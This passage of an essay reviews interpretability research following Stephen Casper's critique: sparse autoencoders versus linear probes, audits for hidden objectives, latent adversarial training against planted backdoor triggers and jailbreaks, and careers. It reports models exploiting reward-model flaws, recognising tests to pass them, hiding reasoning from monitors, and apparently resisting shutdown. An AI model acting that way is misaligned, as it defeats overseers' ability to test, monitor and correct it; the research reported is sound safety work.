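Commenters replied that the blame for the memo lay with a16z, the venture capital firm it came from. One pointed out that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had told the New York Times that many challenges remained. Casper called these points "basically fair" and agreed that Olah and his colleagues were good at saying what they had left to do. But he still thought claims like the one about large models helped spread the misconception.

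Another commenter defended the paper's main purpose, arguing that it's important to know whether SAEs work on large models and that independent researchers can't run that experiment. Someone else asked why the edits to Claude didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that Anthropic had picked edits to suit the features it found and hadn't compared them with other ways of changing a model. He would have liked the researchers to try edits listed in an earlier paper. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE takes a lot of computing power before anyone can make the first edit.

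Casper is right that the comparison with simpler methods is missing. But most of his evidence for safety washing is about publicity, which doesn't establish motive. A company that sincerely wanted safer models could also overpublicize early results.

### Eight more forecasts

By October 2024, when he wrote EIS XIV, Casper was more hopeful. He thought the most impressive interpretability research so far was the 2023 AlphaZero study by Lisa Schut and colleagues. In his view it narrowly counted as useful engineering, because it would have been hard to get the same improvement in expert players' chess by other means.

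Christopher Potts had suggested a second candidate, a fine-tuning method that grew out of interpretability experiments. Casper wasn't convinced, because the method owed more to general inspiration than to a specific discovery about a mechanism. That matters for deciding which research deserves the credit, though not for an engineer choosing a fine-tuning method.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had set up a prediction market on whether anyone would use SAEs or something similar to beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63 percent, which Casper thought surprisingly low. He then made eight forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This time every item had to be competitive with suitable alternatives:

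- 60%: finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the SAE's training data.
- 20%: finding new attacks on the model.
- 20%: detecting anomalies.
- 15%: finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that clearly didn't appear in the SAE's training data.
- 15%: fine-tuning the model through the SAE.
- 15%: making arbitrary edits.
- 10%: latent adversarial attacks or training on the SAE's features.
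- 10%: making the model robust against harmful behaviours that didn't appear in the SAE's training data.

Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, objected to tying Casper's predictions to "the next paper". He said that if his team had good results on any one item, it would probably publish them rather than wait for more. The next paper might also report negative results or have nothing to do with practical uses. Shah therefore thought the probabilities should add up to well under 100 percent, whereas Casper's added up to 165 percent, and he recommended forecasting what would happen by a certain date. Casper replied that he expected about 1.65 successes, but promised not to complain if the next paper did one thing really well.

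Shah had the better argument. How much a team puts into one paper has little to do with how useful its tools are.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and other colleagues of Shah's at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as catching a model that fakes good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible. So the team looked for an ordinary task on which SAEs might have an advantage.

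The chosen task was detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Engineers train the probe on labelled examples, and it takes very little compute to run.

The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless prompts looked harmful because they asked the model to do something like count the words in a dangerous request. The test used jailbreaks and tricks that were not in the training set.

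An ordinary probe can latch onto any accidental pattern in its training data. Smith and colleagues hoped that a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to do this, and so would cope better with new jailbreaks. The opposite happened:

- The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new prompts.
- A probe using one SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
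- A probe using about 20 features did well on prompts like those it had trained on, but was distinctly worse on the new ones.
- Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.
- A linear probe did worse when it worked from the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the SAE was probably discarding information that mattered.

The SAEs did help the team find accidental differences between its harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. But Smith and colleagues thought they could have found them without SAEs with more time.

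Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test under conditions where extra structure ought to help a probe: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones. On average, SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition. SAE probes won on some individual datasets, so the team also tried combining them with baseline probes, but found no combination that consistently beat combinations of baselines alone. Simpler methods also gave similar results to SAEs when the team looked for accidental patterns and bad data.

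*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) repeatedly looked promising at first, then lost their advantage once the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win, tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their experience is good evidence for Casper's view that interpretability tools should be tested against strong baselines, because researchers who stopped at the first comparison would have reported a success.

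Smith and colleagues also cite negative findings on removing dangerous knowledge from models and on steering them. Using their AxBench benchmark, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that telling a model what to do in the prompt steered it better than adjusting SAE features. Adam Karvonen and colleagues did beat the baselines when labelled data was scarce, using SAE features to stop a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches). Smith and colleagues thought successes like this were mostly in niche or contrived settings. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority and said the field had probably invested too much in it, though they didn't think SAEs were useless.

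Samuel Marks, of Anthropic, thought the probing experiment tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make probes work better on new data, because relying on a few sensible concepts may not help with that. Another commenter pointed out that "harmful" in the benchmark is a human category, and the model may have its own slightly different concept. An SAE that captured the model's concept would score worse than a probe trained on the human labels, but it might better predict what the model will do. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the team would have been happy if SAEs had come close, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

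The experiment shows that an engineer who has labelled examples and wants to detect harmful requests should use a linear probe, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs find a model's own concepts.

### Looking for something unknown

A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this requirement explains most of the disagreement, because SAEs may be powerful for discovering unknown concepts even if they are poor for acting on known ones. Marks attributes only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to discovering unforeseen problems, and more to controlling known problems when no data isolates them.

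In March 2025, Anthropic tested whether teams could discover a model's hidden objective. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that one team trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew the ratings were flawed. Reward models are the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three discovered the objective by using SAEs, searching the training data and questioning the model. Anthropic also studied eight auditing techniques more systematically.

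Three successes out of four show that an audit can work, but not how much SAEs contributed. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact words, was also a good way to find the clues in the training data. Marks, who worked on the audit, later said this should lower people's opinion of interpretability as a whole, not only of SAEs, because the data was easier to understand by other means than the team had realised.

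Casper responded favourably, titling EIS XV *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. In a comment under it, he said he was assuming that auditors could steer the model with the relevant SAE features once they had found them. He added that identifying the problem was 80 percent of the challenge, and that in real life people would probably fix it with more adversarial fine-tuning. His view seems a reasonable description of the work, but it is generous by his own standard. If semantic search can also identify the problem and fine-tuning can fix it, the audit isn't evidence that anyone needs an SAE.

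Later tests compared auditing tools directly. AuditBench, published in February 2026, is a collection of models with planted hidden behaviours. AI agents investigating these models did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

Three months later, an interpretability tool produced a better result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model learns to describe internal activity in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. On an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data, which semantic search needs.

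This is much closer to what Casper asked for, since the task is practical and the tool beat its competitors. The result still calls for caution, partly because the inventors ran the comparison themselves. Also, nothing in the training directly rewards faithful descriptions, so a fluent one could still be wrong, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. The tool also differs quite a bit from the mechanistic interpretability Casper criticised in 2023, because it describes what is in a model's activity without working out how the model computes anything.

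Simpler ways of using a model's internals have been improving too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used a model's own neurons instead of an SAE, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. If he is right, most neurons are understandable as they are, and SAEs, which are meant to untangle neurons, should have to outperform them.

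### Tools in use at Anthropic

Anthropic has used some of these methods on models it was about to release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers found the direction in its activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

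This was useful, and the ordinary tests had failed to do it. But the method was very simple, closer to a linear probe than to circuit analysis. The obvious baseline would be a more realistic set of tests, which might also have worked.

By December 2026, Anthropic was relying on interpretability more regularly. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months. The company now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

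The main alternative is to read a model's output, including its written reasoning. Lindsey argues that this is becoming less reliable. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

In 2023 Casper complained that engineers wouldn't choose to use interpretability tools. Some now do, but they work for the company that developed the tools, and his test also requires a comparison with other methods. Evidence that models' written reasoning is getting less informative is a good reason to build another kind of monitor, but it doesn't show how well that monitor works. Anthropic could test this by running the text-based monitors alongside linear probes and monitors that read the model's reasoning, setting them all to raise the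 same number of false alarms, and counting the real problems each one catches.

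## What the critique implies for new researchers

When Casper wrote his series, the AI safety community was making a big push to bring junior researchers into mechanistic interpretability. In his sixth post he gave this as one reason to adjust the field's focus soon. He didn't tell newcomers to stay away. His eleventh post is partly for people entering the field, and in it Casper suggests six kinds of work:

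- Benchmarks. A newcomer would build a test with a known answer, such as a network with a planted trojan, and compare tools on it. Casper wanted more of these for language models. He also wanted software to replace human subjects, who cost his team a lot of time and money, but the model his team tried as a substitute did poorly.
- Red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. The newcomer would use interpretability tools on systems that people actually use, and the results could feed into audits.
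- New tools. This is exploratory work, and Casper especially likes projects that borrow from neighbouring subjects, such as network compression or the study of biological brains.
- Combinations of existing tools. For example, someone could train a network in ways that should make it easier to interpret, then study it with several tools at once.
- Automatic translation of networks into programs. This needs some knowledge of program synthesis, or of methods for distilling a network into a simpler model.
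- Latent adversarial training.

Casper especially recommends that newcomers work on combining interpretability tools, because hardly anyone was studying how the tools interact and the work was "very low-hanging fruit". As a precedent, he cites a 2017 paper by Matteo Hessel and colleagues, who greatly improved a reinforcement learning method just by combining known techniques. His evidence from interpretability is weaker. He calls his own trojan benchmark an excellent example of several tools beating one, but the advantage wasn't statistically significant.

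Casper already wanted people to choose projects by their net safety benefit, which later became the top tier of his scale. For instance, networks that perform better at their main task also tend to be better at noticing anomalous inputs, so someone who improves anomaly detection simply by building a better network hasn't made anything safer than it would have been anyway.

### Latent adversarial training

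Casper's own work on the last item on the list shows what following his advice can produce. In ordinary adversarial training, developers find inputs that make a model fail and train it to handle them. This doesn't help with a trigger that nobody can find. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal activity instead.

Suppose we split a network at some layer. The first part, *f*, turns an input *x* into internal activity, and the second part, *g*, turns that activity into an output. Training then alternates between two steps:

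1. The inner step finds a harmful disturbance, *δ*, to add to *f*(*x*). An algorithm calculates which small change to *δ* would most increase the model's error, makes that change and repeats. If *δ* grows beyond a fixed size, *ε*, the algorithm shrinks it back.
2. The outer step holds *δ* fixed and adjusts the network's weights, *θ*, so that the model gives the right answer, *y*, despite the disturbance.

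With *L* as the measure of error, the whole procedure is:

min over *θ* of Σᵢ [ max over ‖*δ*ᵢ‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *δ*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

Ordinary adversarial training has the same formula, except that it adds *δ* to *x* rather than to *f*(*x*).

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) use disturbances inside the model to stand in for inputs that nobody has thought of, not for attackers who can reach inside it. They planted trojans in several networks and then trained the networks further on clean data, using latent adversarial training, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances. For the language models, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the numbers that represent each word, because an algorithm can't change text itself by small amounts.

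LAT usually gave a better trade-off between normal performance and robustness. In image classification, its improvement was 68 percent greater than ordinary adversarial training's for both unfamiliar attacks and patch trojans, but only 1.5 percent greater for natural-feature trojans. In text classification, the advantage was about 1 percent.

In two text-generation experiments, Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans but used different datasets. Latent adversarial training removed the trojans better in one experiment, and ordinary adversarial training did better in the other. With some settings, all three kinds of training made a trojan more entrenched.

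Casper and colleagues chose which layer to disturb by trying several and comparing normal and robust performance. The method is meant to fix unknown problems, but a developer can't measure robustness to a failure that nobody has found, and a poor choice of settings could make that failure worse.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the method more specific. Their inner step looks for a disturbance that makes a particular harmful answer, *ỹ*, as likely as possible:

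min over *δ*ᵢ of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*ᵢ) + *δ*ᵢ), *ỹ*ᵢ)

The outer step then trains the model to give a harmless answer anyway. Casper was one of the two senior advisers on this paper, which covers three problems:

- Jailbreaks. On Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, a combination that included LAT did as well as or better than a strong rival method, R2D2, on all but one measure. It needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network.
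- Backdoors. The team took five models that gave harmful answers after a secret keyword. For the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the average safety score of the answers was −10.1 at first, −4.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.5 after fine-tuning with LAT. The team didn't use the keyword in training.
- Unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. LAT helped remove dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. But retraining on just two examples recovered 60 percent of the lost performance on average, compared with 75 percent for unlearning without LAT.

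R2D2 uses a lot of computation because it searches for actual pieces of text that break the model. The combination used less, mainly because it included a less computationally intensive kind of adversarial training, which needed about the same amount of computation with or without LAT. LAT added some extra robustness.

The backdoor result is impressive and the most relevant to Casper's original worry about hidden triggers. But the method still depends on knowing roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, since the team needed examples of harmful text. Steiner had raised the same difficulty about the trojan benchmark. The removal was also incomplete, as the treated model scored about 0 with the keyword "ILoveAppleJuice" and 3.9 without it.

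*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that LAT concentrated a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests into fewer directions in its internal activity. This made the model harder to attack with directions taken from other models, but easier to attack with its own.

LAT is a good project by Casper's standard because it has a practical use and people have compared it with alternatives. It requires no understanding of how the network works inside. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that it removes the circuitry behind bad behaviour, but they left that for others to check. A newcomer who follows Casper's list to the end may therefore stop doing interpretability. But the work is within a newcomer's reach. Five of the paper's six core contributors were affiliated with MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors.

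### Reading outside the Alignment Forum

Casper often heard people in safety-focused interpretability tell junior researchers not to read much and to start projects right away. He thinks this leads them to repeat old work under new names, and his main example is superposition.

In 2012, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the "entanglement" of concepts among a network's neurons, and a large literature on "disentanglement" followed. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2016 for the way a word's several meanings share one representation. When Olah and others took up these problems in 2017 and 2020, they hardly engaged with the entanglement research. In 2022, Anthropic researchers tried to separate concepts by making neurons in the same layer compete. Casper points out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, already used a form of this competition.

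Casper is right that the two groups' work overlapped and that they should have read each other's work. It's less clear that the safety researchers wasted their time. Much of the older work was about training networks to keep concepts separate, whereas superposition is also an explanation of how a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. One commenter argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. Another agreed with Casper and gave the further example of causal scrubbing, which resembles earlier academic work on causal abstraction by Potts and others.

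In June 2023, Casper wrote advice for people, mainly undergraduates, who want to do AI safety research. He says they are probably being too parochial if everything they read is on the Alignment Forum or discussed there. He recommends starting with survey papers. The advice he considers most important is to read a lot about one topic and perhaps write a survey of it, as he had done for interpretability.

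Casper wants new researchers to do projects as well as read. "Projects are everything", he writes, and a first project can be someone else's idea and needn't involve AI safety. Nanda's emphasis is different. As Wiblin summarises his advice, new researchers should begin with tiny projects of about two weeks rather than read twenty papers first. A student could follow both by trying a small project, then reading widely before committing months to it. The reading matters most at that second stage, when the student is about to call an idea new.

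### How Casper's own priorities changed

Casper has moved away from interpretability since 2023, though not completely. Posting on the forum as scasper, he was writing about unlearning by December 2023 and about broader safety testing by July 2024. In January 2025 he was still writing about interpretability with Sharkey and colleagues. By April, his profile for a Singapore conference, SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), listed technical AI governance as his field and a research residency at the UK AI Safety Institute.

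Casper has also worked on safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. If two examples are enough to restore most of what a model has unlearned, unlearning is a weak safeguard for such a model. In 2025 he worked with Kyle O'Brien and others on filtering dangerous material out of the training data instead.

Casper's views on what matters had also changed. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (March 2025), he presented safety as a permanent job for institutions rather than a technical problem to solve once. A commenter who works on technical alignment objected that practically every technical alignment researcher he could think of also talks about governance. Casper answered that he cared about how people act, and he thought large parts of the safety community, including most people in interpretability, act as if solving alignment would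 be enough. He also said that alignment is more likely than not already good enough for safety, and that further progress on it speeds up AI and makes misuse more dangerous.

This is a much more radical reason to work on something else than any in the 2023 series. There, Casper complained that interpretability tools didn't work well enough, a problem that better tools would have solved. If he is right about institutions, even an excellent tool might do little good. But readers can accept the argument about tools without the one about institutions, and many will doubt that alignment is already good enough. When Liron Shapira interviewed him in 2026, Casper was about to become an assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School.

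### From a weak field to a career choice

Even if Casper was right that the field had produced little of practical use, one more researcher might still add a lot. If 200 people are analysing toy models by hand, the 201st to do so may contribute almost nothing, while someone who builds a benchmark that the others lack may contribute a lot. The critique is a reason for newcomers to work on something else only if they would mostly repeat existing work, better openings exist elsewhere, and they would be good at the other work.

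There is some evidence that the field is crowded. It grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in the five years to 2025, according to Wiblin. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that it was probably "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other areas of AI safety. He thought the puzzles attract people more than their importance justifies. Interpretability also has better teaching materials than newer areas, and beginners can start without much computing power. But a crowded field can still have neglected problems, and Casper's list was an attempt to name some.

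Nanda mentioned openings elsewhere, in AI control, which is about using models safely even if they are trying to cause harm, and in research that deliberately trains misaligned models to study them. He was also worried that few people seemed excited about actually making AI safe, through work such as adversarial robustness. But a neglected subject doesn't always have places for beginners, because teams can only grow so fast and mentors can only supervise so many people. Nanda advises applying widely, because he would be sad to see someone who could do solid interpretability work apply only to control, just miss the bar and end up doing neither.

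People disagree most about whether skills transfer. Nanda thinks he'd be much less effective in another field, because he likes short feedback loops and finds the problems in interpretability beautiful. Wiblin, his interviewer, doubted that many 19-year-olds are so specialised. Nanda admitted he had no trial data, but said that people who are indifferent should probably go to a more neglected area. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda mentored, now works on control at Redwood Research. Casper also changed fields successfully, though he and Rushing both had research experience by then.

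Nanda runs an interpretability team, so his view that the field has too many applicants is more credible than it would be from a rival. His views on fit are easier to discount, because almost any successful researcher would feel suited to their own subject.

Casper told Filan that if very powerful AI might come soon, many people should be working on applications now. This favours practical work over basic science, inside interpretability or outside it. Tan's claim that AI models can already carry out interpretability studies weakens some of the older career advice. An AI agent could try out many combinations of known tools, so a newcomer may now contribute more by designing good tests and checking results.

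### Staying in the field and changing the work

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind offers researchers a way to accept much of the critique and still work in interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says it has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim, and credits Casper, among others, with making similar points earlier. The team asks researchers to start from a long-term safety goal and then choose a proxy task, a test on today's models that measures progress towards that goal. Its example is Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which serves as a proxy for the same problem in future models.

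Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe, and invent something new only when these fail. People who prefer to explore can follow their curiosity for about two weeks, but should then look for a task that tests what they found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on.

The team applied this to reports that models resist being shut down. Wiblin recounts how Senthooran Rajamanoharan read a model's reasoning and found that it was trying to finish its maths problems, not to preserve itself. The resistance stopped when he changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown was more important. The team had expected to need interpretability tools but didn't use any.

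A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this approach a trap because researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and then have to compete with people who simply adjust prompts or data. Projects survive if they improve a score, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. The critic thinks these researchers could make slower progress than pure engineers and gain less understanding than pure scientists. His example is a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, where nobody can trace which part of the activity produced a given statement.

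The danger is real, but the critic draws too sharp a line between understanding a model and doing well on a task. Some tasks test understanding directly, such as Anthropic's hidden-objective audit or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a bad behaviour. The translation tool also beat its competitors at auditing, so it hasn't yet failed as engineering, even if it has weaknesses as an explanation.

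A harder objection to answer came from a commenter on the DeepMind post, who argued that nobody can plan the most important discoveries this way, and that Darwin could hardly have explained in advance what a theory of evolution would be good for. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and says that some of the field should do it, but argues that too many people already do because they enjoy it. Casper held roughly the same position in 2023. It allows for a newcomer to pursue an unusual idea if they have strong reasons to, but other newcomers would do better to start with a task where they can find out within weeks if they are wrong.
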